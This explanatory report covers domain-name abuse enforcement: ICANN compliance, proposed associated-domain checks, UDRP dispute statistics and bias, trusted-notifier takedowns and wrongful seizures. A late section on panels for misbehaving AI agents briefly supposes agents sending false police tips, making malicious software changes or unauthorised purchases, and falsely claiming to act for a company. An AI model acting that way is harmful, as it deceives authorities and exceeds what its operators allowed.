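Registrars usually lose their accreditation for reasons other than tolerating abuse. Between them, Murphy and CircleID report at least 19 terminations from January to August 2026, and only Trustname's was for abuse. The others had typically stopped paying fees or failed to run a required technical service, such as the directory for looking up registration data. Many were dormant companies with no names left to sell.

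ICANN was slow even in simple cases. In April it terminated eleven registrars, mainly over unpaid fees. Murphy found that it had opened four of those cases three or four years earlier. The other seven registrars shared an owner. ICANN tried to reach them in late 2024, but did not pursue the matter again until February 2026. In June 2025 it renewed the accreditation of a Chinese registrar, Wanyuhulian, which was at least nine months behind with its fees and had not supplied updated details of its address, officers and owners. A dormant registrar's debts do little harm to the public, but renewing a contract without knowing who owns and runs the company is more worrying, because ICANN has to be able to find a registrar to discipline it.

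ICANN's reliance on complaints is a deeper weakness. A victim has to know that ICANN exists, complain to the registrar first and then submit a second complaint to ICANN in the right form. In several of the Trustname cases, the registrar did nothing until ICANN opened a file on the particular domain names. ICANN was then in effect handling Trustname's abuse complaints, but only for the few victims who completed both steps.

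People also disagree about the scale of abuse. CircleID's *DNS Abuse and Criminal Infrastructure* cites research suggesting that criminals may control a large share of newly registered generic names, and questions whether ICANN's definitions and enforcement are keeping pace. Much of the dispute concerns a report by Interisle, a research firm that uses blocklists to count malicious registrations. CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn't, About DNS Abuse* objects that such counts mix signs of a bad reputation with evidence a registrar could act on. Interisle's researchers replied in CircleID's *What the i2Coalition Article Misses About DNS Abuse* that blocklist data is reliable and that policymakers should put more weight on prevention.

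The two sides are partly answering different questions. A name on a blocklist does not prove that its registrar received good evidence and ignored it, so Interisle's counts do not show how many registrars are in breach. But even if ICANN enforced its contracts so strictly that every registrar complied, criminals could still buy names in bulk, because a registrar's duty to stop abuse begins only once there is evidence about a name.

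In ICANN's defense, NetBeacon also says that the compliance department usually works with registrars to improve their practices, and that the public sees something only when this fails. Quiet correction is often better for victims than a long formal dispute. The ratio of about 530 investigations to four breach notices is consistent with this account, but it is equally consistent with undue leniency, and outsiders cannot tell which explains it. Trustname's customers and the targets of its phishing pages learned of the February remediation plan only in June, after it had failed.

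### Choosing registrars by their record

ICANN has started looking for problem registrars without waiting for complaints. In July 2025 it began an audit of the registrars with the highest concentration of reported DNS abuse over 13 months. By April 2026 all of them had answered its questions, and ICANN was still reviewing the answers, according to Hedlund.

A faster programme, the proactive enforcement framework, was in development at the same time. ICANN's slides for an April 2026 meeting of registries and registrars describe how it is meant to work. Each quarter, a scoring model picks about five to seven companies, using:

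- concentrations of reported abuse and suspicious patterns of registration;
- how quickly the company deals with abusive names;
- its compliance history, including whether earlier remediation plans worked;
- outside intelligence.

ICANN spends the first three weeks of the 12-week cycle gathering data and choosing companies. In the remaining nine, it tells each company what the data showed, examines how the company handles abuse and verifies any promised changes. It will judge the programme partly by whether the companies' scores improve and their abusive names go offline sooner over the next two quarters. It plans to set numerical targets for both measures once it has a baseline.

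This is a sensible way to deal with unreported abuse, because a registrar with many abusive names can be reviewed even if nobody complains about it in the right form. But the programme is small, at 20 to 28 reviews a year, and slow compared with the abuse. Trustname's public case, from the first breach notice to termination, took about as long as one review. The model also skips companies already facing detailed questions about abuse in another enforcement action. This avoids duplication, but the framework would have added nothing once ICANN was pursuing Trustname. ICANN plans to publish quarterly figures, while the scores and correspondence will go into its portal for registries and registrars.

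### Checking a customer's other names

ICANN's contracts do not currently require a registrar that confirms abuse of one domain name to check what else the same customer has registered, so a fraudster with a hundred phishing names may lose them only one at a time. The Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), the part of ICANN that develops policy for generic names, is working on a rule that would require these "associated domain checks".

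GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026), published on 18 August, makes eight preliminary recommendations. A registrar with actionable evidence that someone is using a name for DNS abuse would have to look for associated names and investigate whether they are being used for abuse too. The duty would apply even if the original abuse had stopped, which matters for phishing pages that last only a few hours. It would not apply to compromised names.

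Suppose the bank's customer reports one fake login page, and the account behind it holds 40 other domain names. Twelve of them contain the names of banks and use the same name servers. The registrar would investigate those 12 and perhaps the rest, depending on the evidence. It could use the information it normally has, such as account details, naming patterns, shared infrastructure and earlier reports, but it would not have to obtain new data. If eight of the names hosted phishing pages, the existing rules would require it to act against them. The link to the first name would justify investigating the others, but not suspending them.

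That separation matters because an association can mislead. If the account belongs to a reseller or a privacy service, the 40 names may have 40 unrelated owners. The working group lists this among the risks of "over-association" and warns against assuming that shared attributes mean shared control. This mistake would be even easier to make with AI agents, since thousands of unrelated operators may run agents on the same model and cloud servers. Payment details or a shared account would usually be better evidence of a single operator.

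Public comments have focused on the same danger. CircleID's *ICANN Commenters Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks* found broad support for the idea of such checks among submissions filed by 22 September. Fatima Cambronero, commenting as an individual, proposed separate standards of evidence for starting a check, for linking another name to it and for acting against that name. A group representing internet service providers asked ICANN to measure false positives, appeals and reinstatements. The ICANN Business Constituency (2026) had earlier called for mandatory, time-limited checks and a way for registrants to seek redress.

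An ICANN study reported in October suggests that the checks would often find associated names. Using public data, the researchers found such names for 56.4 per cent of the malicious registrations they examined, according to CircleID's *ICANN Study Links 56% of Malicious Domains to Related Registrations*. A registrar might find more because it can also see its customers' accounts. But the figure does not show that all the associated names were abusive.

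A fraudster could still escape much of the effect by spreading domain names across several registrars, because each would have to check only its own customers. Domain Brief's *Die Regierungen wollen strengere Regeln gegen Missbrauch, bevor neue Endungen online gehen* reports that the governments' committee wants registrars to exchange information. That would help expose such campaigns, but it would also spread personal data and any mistaken suspicions between companies.

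The GNSO's council requested a study of the issue in August 2025 and voted to start policy work that December, a pace that a speaker in a briefing transcribed by ICANN (2026) called "lightning speed from an ICANN standpoint". The initial report appeared six months before its planned date of February 2027. Under the timetable presented in June by the NCSG, which represents non-commercial users within ICANN, the final report is due to reach the council by June 2027. In a statement of 26 October 2026, after a meeting in Bali, the governments asked ICANN to have the rule in force before the next group of new top-level domains goes live, but they did not make this request formal consensus advice to ICANN's Board. Registrars will not have to run the checks until the council and the Board approve the policy and ICANN puts it into effect.

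## How independent panels decide trademark disputes over domains

The contractual duty to stop DNS abuse does not cover ordinary trademark disputes. Suppose a bank called Northfield finds that a stranger has registered northfield-bank.com and filled it with advertisements for other lenders. Nobody is stealing passwords there, so the registrar does not have to suspend the name. Northfield would also rather own the name than have it suspended, because someone else could register it later.

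Trademark owners usually challenge domain names through the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP), under which private panels decide whether a registrant must give up a name that resembles someone else's trademark. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, recommended such a procedure, and ICANN adopted the UDRP in 1999. The policy targets cybersquatting, the practice of registering other people's trademarks as domain names to profit from them.

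### A court built into the registration contract

Every registrar accredited by ICANN includes the UDRP in its contract with customers, so anyone who registers a name under a generic top-level domain has agreed to it, even if they haven't read it. The policy's text, reproduced in ICANN's *Draft Updates to Implement EPDP Curative Rights Recommendations* (2026), requires the registrant to submit to the procedure when a trademark owner complains. The panel decides the case even if the registrant ignores the complaint. *ICANN and Antitrust*, an early critique, objects that this uniform policy ended competition between registrars over how to handle disputes and favoured trademark owners even in doubtful cases. But if registrars could compete on dispute rules, cybersquatters would choose the one with the weakest rules.

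The complainant has to prove three things:

- The domain name is identical or confusingly similar to a trademark in which the complainant has rights.
- The registrant has no rights or legitimate interests in the name.
- The registrant registered the name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

The policy gives examples of bad faith, such as registering a name mainly to sell it to the trademark owner at a profit, or using it to attract visitors who confuse it with the trademark. The advertisements on northfield-bank.com probably fit the second example. A registrant can defend herself by showing that she was already preparing a genuine business under the name before she heard of the dispute, that people commonly know her by it, or that she is making fair, non-commercial use of it. For example, a society that looks after the river bank in a town called Northfield would have a good defense.

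Northfield files its complaint with one of five providers approved by ICANN. WIPO is the largest, followed by Forum, an American company formerly called the National Arbitration Forum (NAF). The others are in the Czech Republic, Asia and Canada. The provider appoints one or three panelists, often trademark lawyers, who decide from written submissions. *Repairing Trust in Domain Name Disputes Practices* (Adjibi, Avgetidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the timetable.

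| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Registrar confirms who holds the name | 2 business days |
| Registrant responds | 20 days |
| Provider appoints the panel | 25 days for one member, 35 for three |
| Panel decides | 14 days from its appointment |
| Registrar waits before carrying out a transfer or cancellation | 10 business days |

The registrar also locks the name so that the registrant cannot transfer it during the case, but the website stays online. The complainant pays all the fees unless it asked for one panelist and the registrant wants three, when the two split them. Adjibi and colleagues estimate that complainants spend an average of $1,720 without a lawyer and $4,592 with one, assuming a flat legal fee of $3,000. In the US lawsuits they looked at, filed by people who had lost a UDRP case, legal fees of about $100,000 were common.

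A panel can only cancel the registration or transfer it to the complainant. It cannot award damages or costs. Complainants nearly always ask for a transfer, because anyone, including the same cybersquatter, can register a cancelled name again (GigaLaw, *Domain Names in UDRP Cases Spike 41%*, 2026).

Either side can go to court before or after the panel's decision. The ten-business-day wait gives a losing registrant time to sue the complainant, generally in a court where the registrar has its main office or where her registration lists her address. If she sends the registrar proof of the lawsuit in time, the registrar doesn't act on the decision until the parties settle or the court case ends. Otherwise it carries out the decision without a court having considered the dispute. Few people would spend $100,000 on a lawsuit to keep a name that cost them $10, so for most registrants the panel's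 decision is final.

A decision typically comes about two months after filing, according to GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025* (2026), which is quick by court standards but slow for dealing with online abuse. Adjibi and colleagues found that WIPO had appointed only 11 per cent of its one-member panels on time, and Forum 51 per cent. They estimated from changes in name servers that registrars took a median of 24 business days to hand over the names after a decision. Of 5,678 names that at least one security scanner had flagged as malicious, nearly half took longer than that, up to 80 business days. Northfield can tolerate that delay for a page of advertisements, but for a phishing page it would need the registrar to suspend the name under its duty to act on abuse.

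### A faster procedure that few people use

ICANN also offers trademark owners the Uniform Rapid Suspension system (URS) for clear cases. The complainant has to prove much the same things as in the UDRP, but by "clear and convincing" evidence, which is a higher standard. The registry must lock the name within 24 hours of receiving notice of the complaint, according to ICANN's *URS Complaint Process and Metrics Overview*. If the complainant wins, the registry suspends the name but does not transfer it to the complainant. The suspension lasts for the rest of the registration period, which the complainant can pay to extend by a year.

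The URS gives registrants more chances to correct a mistake than the UDRP does. A registrant who missed the deadline can still respond within six months and have the case reviewed from the start. Either side can also appeal within the system, which the UDRP does not allow.

The URS is cheaper and usually faster than the UDRP, but trademark owners rarely use it. GigaLaw's *Domain Dispute Digest* (2025), a statistical report from a law firm that handles such cases, counts 25 URS decisions in the second quarter of 2025, compared with 2,077 under the UDRP. GigaLaw attributes the difference to the URS's higher burden of proof, its temporary remedy and the fact that it does not cover .com. GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise Almost 10%* (2025) reports that URS decisions in the third quarter fell by almost 27 per cent from a year earlier. Most complainants evidently prefer to wait longer and pay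 more for a procedure that gives them the name.

### Who wins, and who never answers

WIPO received a record 6,282 domain name cases in 2025, up from 6,168 in 2024, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). Those figures include disputes under the separate policies of some country-code domains. GigaLaw (2026) found that UDRP decisions across all five providers rose by more than 11 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, and that WIPO issued 56.5 per cent of them.

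Complainants win nearly all the cases that reach a decision. GigaLaw's figures for the second quarter of 2025 break the results down by provider.

| Provider | Decisions | Names transferred or cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| WIPO | 1,179 | 95.4% |
| Forum | 614 | 92.9% |
| Czech Arbitration Court | 227 | 97.8% |
| Asian Domain Name Dispute Resolution Centre | 46 | 97.8% |
| Canadian International Internet Dispute Resolution Centre | 11 | 66.7% |

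Complainants' high success rate does not prove that panels are biased. ICANN designed the policy for flagrant cases, complainants pay to file, and sensible lawyers advise against filing weak cases. The figures also leave out cases that the parties settled before a decision.

Most registrants never respond to the complaint. CircleID's *UDRP Panelists* (2019) reports that more than three quarters of the 55,000 cases decided by then were undefended. *The Cost of Silence*, by Adjibi, Kleiman and colleagues, examined 42,306 disputes filed between July 2015 and November 2025 and found that registrants had responded in only 3,190, which left 92 per cent undefended. The sample covers decisions in English about a single name and leaves out cases in which the registrant agreed to a transfer, so it does not give the rate for the whole system.

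| Registrant | Share of cases won |
|---|---|
| Did not respond | 2.7% |
| Responded without a lawyer | 26.4% |
| Responded with a lawyer | 53.1% |

Much of the gap in outcomes between registrants who respond and those who don't must reflect the cases themselves, since a registrant with a good defence has more reason to hire a lawyer than a fraudster with forty domains has to defend one of them. To separate the merits of a case from the effect of responding, *Who Should Judge and Sanction Misbehaving AI Agents: Lessons from Domain Name Enforcement* used language models to extract the facts that panels had relied on, then grouped disputes with similar facts. In 1,359 cases, a registrant who didn't respond lost even though every registrant in the same group who did respond won.

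That number is weaker evidence than it looks. Responding registrants did better in 356 groups, but those groups contained only 577 contested cases, fewer than two each on average, so "every registrant" often means one or two people. In another 676 groups, silent and responding registrants won equally often. The researchers also caution that similar wording does not make two cases legally equivalent, and that a registrant's explanation may change what the same facts mean. For example, an offer to sell a name suggests bad faith if the seller was targeting a trademark, but not if she deals in dictionary-word domains.

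Panels also cited fewer facts when the registrant was silent, even on whether the complainant had a valid trademark. Her silence does not easily explain this, because a trademark's validity does not depend on her response. In undefended cases, panels cited more facts about the trademark when they ruled against the complainant than when they ruled in its favour. This suggests that some panels take more care to justify a decision to the party who paid and is certain to read it.

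### Does choosing the provider buy a better result?

The complainant chooses the provider and usually pays the whole fee, so a provider that wants more business has a reason to please trademark owners. The provider alone picks the panelist in a one-member case, while the parties have a large say in who sits on a three-member panel. *ICANN domain name dispute process appears biased* (Geist, 2001) tested for such bias by comparing the two kinds of panel across all 3,094 decisions issued up to 7 July 2001. Complainants won 83 per cent of cases before one panelist and 60 per cent before three.

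Geist also found that NAF had given 53 per cent of its one-member cases to six people, who ruled for complainants 94 per cent of the time. WIPO had given none of its 1,629 one-member cases to either of two panelists considered sympathetic to registrants.

Critics replied that Geist had mixed defended and undefended cases. If registrants who do not respond mostly face one panelist, complainants will win more often before one panelist even if panelists are unbiased. Geist (2002), in *Domain Dispute Bias Goes From Bad to Worse*, answered with an analysis of 4,332 decisions. In contested cases alone, complainants won 68 per cent before one panelist and 46 per cent before three. This gap of 22 percentage points was close to the original 23, so undefended cases did not explain the difference.

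Another possible explanation is that parties pay for three panelists when they expect a close decision, so those panels hear harder cases. Geist's data lend this some support, because complainants had requested most of the three-member panels, which they would be unlikely to do if one panelist were always the safer choice. Adjibi and colleagues reached the same view from a much larger set of 90,153 disputes. They also found that complainants usually won less than half of contested cases before three panelists, compared with more than 70 per cent before one at nearly every provider.

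Geist's comparison between providers is more troubling. In contested cases decided by a single panelist, complainants won about 70 per cent of the time at WIPO and NAF but only 50 per cent at eResolution, a Montreal provider. WIPO and NAF came to hold almost 95 per cent of the market, and eResolution closed in December 2001, saying that it could not compete with rivals that favoured complainants. Case difficulty is a less convincing explanation here, because complainants with weak cases had the most reason to avoid eResolution, which should have raised complainants' success rate there and lowered it at WIPO and NAF.

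Complainants now win at similar rates at the large providers, but their lawyers may still choose a provider by its win rate. Adjibi and colleagues looked for law firms that switched providers right after a loss, or that alternated between providers but tended to favour the one where they had won more often. These firms handled 26,977 disputes, or 30 per cent of the total. That figure is better read as an upper limit on how many disputes were affected, because it includes every dispute handled by a firm whose overall pattern looked suspicious. The researchers also correlated past win rates with the choices a model predicted, but the model already used those win rates as an input, so some correlation could appear even if lawyers paid little attention to them.

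There was less sign of corrupt decisions. Among the busiest panelists, the researchers found only nine disputes in which a panelist had ruled for a company that the panelist's law firm went on to represent, typically about three years later. The concentration of cases persisted. *Study on NAF Domain Name Dispute Resolution Finds Disproportionate Panelist Allocation* (Geist, 2010) reported a follow-up study by the lawyer Zak Muscovitch, which found that one panelist had handled nearly 10 per cent of almost 10,000 NAF cases.

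The evidence for a bad incentive is stronger than the evidence for biased decisions. The incentive is still worth removing, and doing so would be fairly easy. Adjibi and colleagues suggest assigning cases to providers at random, or using three panelists in every case. Cases with three panelists took only about a week longer than those with one.

### Complaints brought in bad faith

Trademark owners can also abuse the UDRP by using it in bad faith to try to take a name from its rightful holder, which is called reverse domain name hijacking. In a 2025 case over ks.com, a panel found that the complainant had posed as defunct companies, submitted the registrant's cancelled trademark certificate and apparently fabricated a document. The panel condemned the complaint's "outright lies" and left the name with the registrant.

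The rules require a panel to declare an abusive complaint, known as reverse domain name hijacking, in its published decision, but they set no penalty. The complainant loses its fee, which it would have lost anyway, and can file against someone else the next day. The registrant cannot recover the cost of her defence. GigaLaw reports that panels found hijacking in 1.3 per cent of decisions in the second quarter of 2025.

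The true rate is probably higher. Adjibi and colleagues note that panels have no guidelines on when to make the finding and that registrants gain little by asking for it. Some registrants also give up their names after a threatening letter, before any case begins. In the cases the researchers studied, panels most often made the finding because the complainant offered no evidence that the registrant had acquired the name in bad faith. Another common reason was that the registrant had held the name long before the trademark existed, which a complainant could check in a few minutes.

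### A review that has yet to start

ICANN planned to review its trademark procedures in two phases. The first, mainly on the URS, took more than four years and ended in 2020. Five years later, ICANN had still not put all of its recommendations into effect. The second phase, on the UDRP, had not begun by December 2025, when WIPO and ICA issued the *Final Report of the WIPO-ICA UDRP Review Project Team* (2025) to give it a head start. ICA, the Internet Commerce Association, represents domain name investors, who are often on the opposite side from WIPO's customers.

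According to Hogan Lovells' *Domain Name News November/December 2025* (2025), all 16 members of the project team supported the idea of an internal appeal but warned that parties could abuse it and that many procedural questions remained open. The report rejects a wholesale revision of the policy and argues that changes should rest mainly on the experience of panelists, lawyers, parties and providers. These people know the system best, but most of them earn their living from it, and the group includes few registrants who never answered a complaint.

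ICANN has moved further on the narrower problem of disputes that registrants lose to intergovernmental organisations. Under a draft it published for comment in June 2026, these registrants could take the case to binding arbitration, where new arbitrators would hear it from the beginning. The registrar would not carry out the panel's decision in the meantime. If ICANN adopts the draft, this small group will have an alternative to court that other registrants lack.

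### Could panels judge agents in the same way?

UDRP panels can work cheaply because they answer one narrow question and leave difficult trademark disputes to the courts. No single test would fit all complaints about AI agents, since a false police tip, a malicious software change and an unauthorised purchase would each need their own rule. Some complaints would be narrow enough for a panel, such as one that an agent had falsely presented itself as working for Northfield. But bad faith would often be the wrong test, because an operator may not have chosen what its agent did in the way a registrant chooses a domain name. A panel that required bad faith would probably have dismissed the Philadelphia police's complaint.

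A trademark owner can gather most of its evidence without the registrant's help, using the trademark certificate, the registration date and screenshots of the website. In a dispute over an agent, the operator would hold most of the evidence. UDRP panels may draw conclusions from a registrant's silence, but if operators ignored complaints as often as registrants do, a panel for agents would decide most cases on the complainant's account alone. Such a panel would need at least a reliable way to notify operators and a right to reopen the case, as in the URS.

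A registrar can carry out a UDRP decision without the losing side's cooperation by changing its own records. Suspending an agent's registration could work the same way if operators had accepted the panel's authority by contract, although the agent could keep running elsewhere. Transferring a domain to the winner has no useful equivalent for agents. A trademark owner like Northfield pays for a UDRP case because it can get the name, but the police would have no use for an agent that sent them a false tip. Someone other than the victims would therefore probably have to fund the panels, and that funder should not also choose the panelists.

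Two months is also far too long to leave a harmful agent running, so someone other than the panel would have to stop it first, and the panel would then decide whether it may run again.

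## Takedowns without a court order, wrongful suspensions and appeals

A UDRP panel invites a registrant to respond before she loses her domain name. Many other names go offline because a film studio, police force or customs agency has told a registry or registrar that someone is misusing them. These routes are quicker than a panel and far cheaper than a lawsuit, but they depend on the accuser being right, and a registrant who has done nothing wrong may have no right to be heard.

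### Hollywood's agreement with Donuts

In February 2016 the Motion Picture Association of America, which represents the major Hollywood studios, agreed to become a trusted notifier for Donuts, a registry that ran almost 200 top-level domains, including .movie and .theater. A trusted notifier is an organisation whose takedown requests a registry or registrar has agreed to handle faster or with less checking. Under the terms in MPAA (2016), every referral had to include clear evidence of pervasive copyright infringement and a statement that the association had already tried the registrar and the hosting company. Donuts and the registrar would then contact the site's operator and look for more evidence. If either concluded that the site was breaking the law, and therefore Donuts' own rules, it could suspend the name at its discretion. The announcement did not mention any way to appeal.

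Murphy reported that the studios referred 12 names in the first year. Registrars suspended seven, Donuts took down three and a hosting company dealt with one. Donuts took no action on the twelfth after talking to the registrar and the registrant, because it was unsure how the site's operators were connected with the material. This suggests that Donuts checked the referrals it received. Donuts said it knew of no registrant who had contested a suspension. But it did not publish the names, so outsiders could not see how blatant the piracy was.

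The requests stayed rare after Donuts became Identity Digital. TorrentFreak's *RIAA’s Pirate Domain Name Policing Efforts Are Unspectacular* reports that the film industry flagged six web addresses in the second quarter of 2022 and four in the third. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), also a trusted notifier, flagged none. When TorrentFreak asked for details, the film group cited a non-disclosure agreement. The registry's ordinary work against phishing and other abuse is much larger. Identity Digital's *Anti-Abuse Report Q3 2026* (2026) counts 8,922 names on hold in three months. In the same quarter, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity and trusted notifier that finds child sexual abuse images online, reported 26 names.

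Meta obtained trusted notifier status from the registrar group Newfold Digital by suing one of Newfold's subsidiaries. The 2021 lawsuit accused the subsidiary of registering expired domain names, including at least 78 that infringed Meta's trademarks. Newfold announced a settlement in September 2026. Murphy (2026) reports that Newfold will hand over the disputed names, pay Meta an undisclosed sum and give it a fast track for taking down names that Meta believes infringe its trademarks or are used in other schemes.

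Unlike Donuts, which chose its notifier, Newfold gave Meta the status to end a lawsuit, so the status is little indication of how accurate Meta's requests will be. Without the fast track, Meta would have to prove a trademark claim to a UDRP panel. It may now be able to avoid that step, depending on how closely Newfold checks requests from a company it has just had to pay.

### Police requests for .uk names

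British police forces and regulators have a similar arrangement with Nominet, the registry for .uk. *The Tax Man to get domain takedown powers* (Murphy, 2026) describes it as essentially a trusted notifier programme. Nominet's *Criminal Practices Policy* (2026) lists 15 agencies, from the National Crime Agency to the Veterinary Medicines Directorate. When one of them certifies in writing that someone is using a name for crime, Nominet makes administrative checks, gives the registrant at least 48 hours' notice, and then suspends the name or redirects it to an information page. Senior managers can approve an immediate suspension if there is significant evidence of imminent harm to the public. A .uk name stays suspended for at least 24 months, after which Nominet cancels it and anyone may register it.

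Nominet does not decide whether a crime has taken place. It says that it lacks the expertise and that the agencies answer for their decisions through public procedures. A registrant who disagrees therefore has to complain first to the agency that accused her. She can then go to an ombudsman, the police complaints body or a court, depending on the agency. Nominet's own complaints procedure covers only how it applied the policy.

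Nominet bans domain names that promote serious sexual offences, and judges for itself whether a name does so. According to Nominet's *Criminality Report 2018* (2018), registrants at the time had 30 days to appeal against that judgment to an independent outside body. Nominet offered no equivalent appeal to a trader whom the police accused of selling counterfeit shoes.

Nominet publishes its counts for years ending on 31 October.

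| Year | Suspended at an agency's request | Suspended through Nominet's own detection |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3,889 | – |
| 2017 | 16,632 | – |
| 2018 | 32,813 | – |
| 2019 | 28,937 | – |
| 2020 | 22,158 | about 5,000 |
| 2021 | 3,434 | about 5,500 |
| 2022 | 2,106 | 6,113 |
| 2023 | 1,193 | 8,141 |
| 2024 | 913 | 10,664 |

The first figure comes from internetnews.me (2016), which also reports that Nominet denied 16 requests that year. At the peak in 2018, the Police Intellectual Property Crime Unit alone accounted for 32,669 suspensions. Nominet's *Over 28,000 domains suspended as law enforcement and industry keep .UK safe* puts the following year's total at about 0.22 per cent of all .uk names. Suspensions fell by 85 per cent between 2020 and 2021, largely because fewer counterfeit shops were choosing .uk, according to TechRadar's *Law enforcement cracks the whip on dodgy .UK domains*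 (2021). Nominet's *Reporting of malicious domains by law enforcement is down* (2024) suggests that criminals may be moving to other top-level domains. If so, the policy has protected .uk's reputation more than it has reduced crime.

Nearly every request leads to a suspension. In 2018, 114 of 32,927 requests (about 0.3 per cent) did not, and Nominet's *Online Criminal Activity 2020* (2020) gives 47 of 22,205 (about 0.2 per cent). Not all of these were refusals, because some requests were duplicates and some names had already changed hands under a court order. The agencies may be very accurate, but Nominet's acceptance rate is no evidence of that, because it would accept a wrong certification as readily as a right one if the paperwork was in order.

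Nominet now suspends far more names on its own initiative than at the agencies' request, by a ratio of almost 12 to one in 2024. Its Domain Watch tool uses machine learning to flag suspicious new registrations, which are put on hold while staff ask whether the names have a legitimate use. Nominet also investigates older names that appear in other companies' threat data, which accounts for most of the recent growth it reports (Nominet, 2025).

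The investigations seem to affect the outcome. Nominet's *Tackling Online Criminal Activity* (2025) records that 8,820 threat reports led to 6,315 suspensions, so more than a quarter did not end in one. An automated filter also flagged 1,012 names that might promote sexual offences, and staff suspended none of them. If Nominet had acted on that filter without a human check, every suspension would have been a mistake by its own standards.

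Parliament has put part of the voluntary system into law. Murphy reports that the Crime and Policing Act, passed in April 2026, gives several of the listed agencies statutory takedown powers. Nominet plans to add the tax authority, which is getting similar powers, to its list so that the authority can report tax scams and sites that impersonate it.

### Two seizures in the United States

A government seizure normally starts with a warrant, so a judge has looked at the case before the domain name goes offline. Two American examples show that this check can give little protection.

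On 11 February 2011, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, targeted ten domain names allegedly linked to child sexual abuse images. It also took down mooo.com, where the FreeDNS service let the public create free subdomains. About 84,000 websites went offline, according to WJLTA's *Department of Homeland Security Mistakenly Shuts Down 84,000 Web Sites* (2011). Visitors saw a government banner about child pornography offences and their penalties.

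The authorities reversed the seizure after a day and a half, but the banners took another three days to disappear completely, according to HuffPost's *U.S. Anti-Child Pornography Operation Accidentally Shuts Down 84,000 Sites*. Computers around the internet store domain records temporarily, so a correction does not reach everyone at once. The owner of a small shop under mooo.com lost several days of business and had to explain to customers why her site had displayed a banner accusing her of a serious crime. Checking before the seizure whether other people's sites depended on the name could have prevented this.

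ICE seized Dajaz1.com, a hip-hop blog, over Thanksgiving weekend in 2010. Courthouse News reports that the RIAA had alleged the blog linked to four tracks before their release. Many of the allegedly infringing links had reportedly come from artists and record labels, including Kanye West and a vice president of a major label, but no one asked the owner, who could have explained this on the first day.

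Instead, the government obtained three secret extensions of its deadline to build a case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, helped get the court records unsealed. EFF says they show that the government told the judge it was waiting for rights holders and the RIAA to evaluate a sample of the material. The government never received enough evidence to bring a case, and it returned the name after nearly 13 months without explanation. Gizmodo's *Feds Seized Hip Hop Site for a Year Waiting for Proof* reports about 750 seizures in two years under the same programme.

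Techdirt's *After Illegally Censoring Websites For Five Years On Bogus Copyright Charges* (2015) describes two more names that the government held longer, for five years, before returning them. ICE had defended its seizures by saying that nobody had challenged them, but by Techdirt's account the owners of five names had. The handful of known failures among 750 seizures may understate the error rate, because these cases came to light through owners who fought back or journalists and lawyers who took an interest. Nobody knows how many other owners had a good defence and gave up.

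### The case against private takedowns, and the defence

EFF objects to private takedown deals because a company can lose its whole website before anyone proves the accusation against it. In 2016 it predicted that media companies would promote the Donuts agreement as a norm and push all registries to disable sites "on a mere accusation of infringement" (CircleID, *TLD Operators Should Not Police Content, Says EFF*, 2016). EFF later pointed to signs that the practice was spreading. The registry Radix had made a similar agreement with the film industry, and some registries took down pharmacy sites at the request of groups affiliated with US drug companies. Public Interest Registry had also proposed a copyright enforcement system for .org, but withdrew the plan after EFF publicised it.

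Secrecy makes these agreements harder to challenge. Murphy reports that Stoltz, of EFF, calls them "shadow regulation" because private parties regulate content between themselves. A registrant can read a statute to learn what it forbids, but she may not know that a trusted notifier agreement exists until she loses a domain name because of it.

The law professor Annemarie Bridy was more concerned with ICANN's part. She points out that copyright owners had made voluntary agreements with other internet companies before, but this was the first to rely on the companies that run the internet's core technical functions. In her view, ICANN's contracts made the programme possible, yet ICANN "did nothing to secure any procedural protections" or common standards for registrants (quoted in CircleID's *ICANN Drifting Toward Online Content Regulation, Says Law Professor*, 2017).

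Donuts replied that the programme had affected only a handful of names, all used for clearly illegal activity. C-IP2's *Trusted Notifier Program Defended Against Misleading Rhetoric* (2017), from a university intellectual property centre, calls the programme a success for registrants too, but cites Donuts' own summary as evidence. Paul Vixie, an internet engineer who had endorsed the agreement at its launch, stressed in a reply to Bridy on CircleID (2017) that such agreements were nonbinding and that no money changed hands. Identity Digital now has formal contracts with its notifiers. These include standards of evidence and require a notifier to approach the providers closest to the content before asking the registry to act.

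Registries also argue that they need help from notifiers who know the subject. They receive more reports than their staff can assess in time, according to CircleID's *Trusted Notifier Arrangements Require Trust* (2022). The argument is most convincing for child sexual abuse images, because specialists have already verified the material and most registry employees should not have to look at it. It is less convincing for trademarks, because the notifier has a commercial interest in the outcome.

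EFF's prediction about the number of requests has not come true at Identity Digital, where the film industry was making fewer than ten a quarter in 2022. EFF's procedural objection is stronger. Donuts relied on the fact that nobody had contested a suspension, but registrants with nowhere to appeal will often stay silent even when they are innocent. But a registrar that insists on a court order in every case, as Trustname said it would, will leave phishing pages online long after they have done their damage. A court order also would not have been enough to protect Dajaz1, whose owner needed a chance to answer the accusation.

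The Trusted Notifier Network, a business launched in March 2026, is trying to expand the model. Its chief executive, Alban Kwan, writes in CircleID's *Where Does the Trusted Notifier Fit* that it was signing up two or three companies a month before ICANN opened its latest round of top-level domains. He argues that national regulators cannot deal with a phishing site whose victims, domain and server are all in different countries. The network promises to use "accountability, rewards and indemnity" to align the interests of victims, notifiers and internet companies, a list that leaves out registrants. If the indemnity covers a registrar against claims by customers it has wrongly suspended, the registrar will have even less reason to be careful, unless the notifier pays for its own mistakes.

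### Seventy-three names and a form letter

In July 2026 a participant described a recent suspension to the ICANN working group on associated domain checks. A registrar had disabled 73 domain names in one customer's account and locked the account. It sent the customer a single form notice, with one internal reference number, saying that the account posed a high risk and that the names seemed to be recent registrations made for abuse. The registrar did not specify the kind of abuse or give evidence about any particular name, and it told the customer that the decision was final.

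At least four of the names reportedly did not belong to the customer. Many of the others were short or dictionary words of the kind that domain investors buy to resell. The registrar's account is missing, and some of the 73 names may well have been abusive. But attributing four names to the wrong person is a factual error, and the customer could have corrected it in one email if the registrar had been willing to read it.

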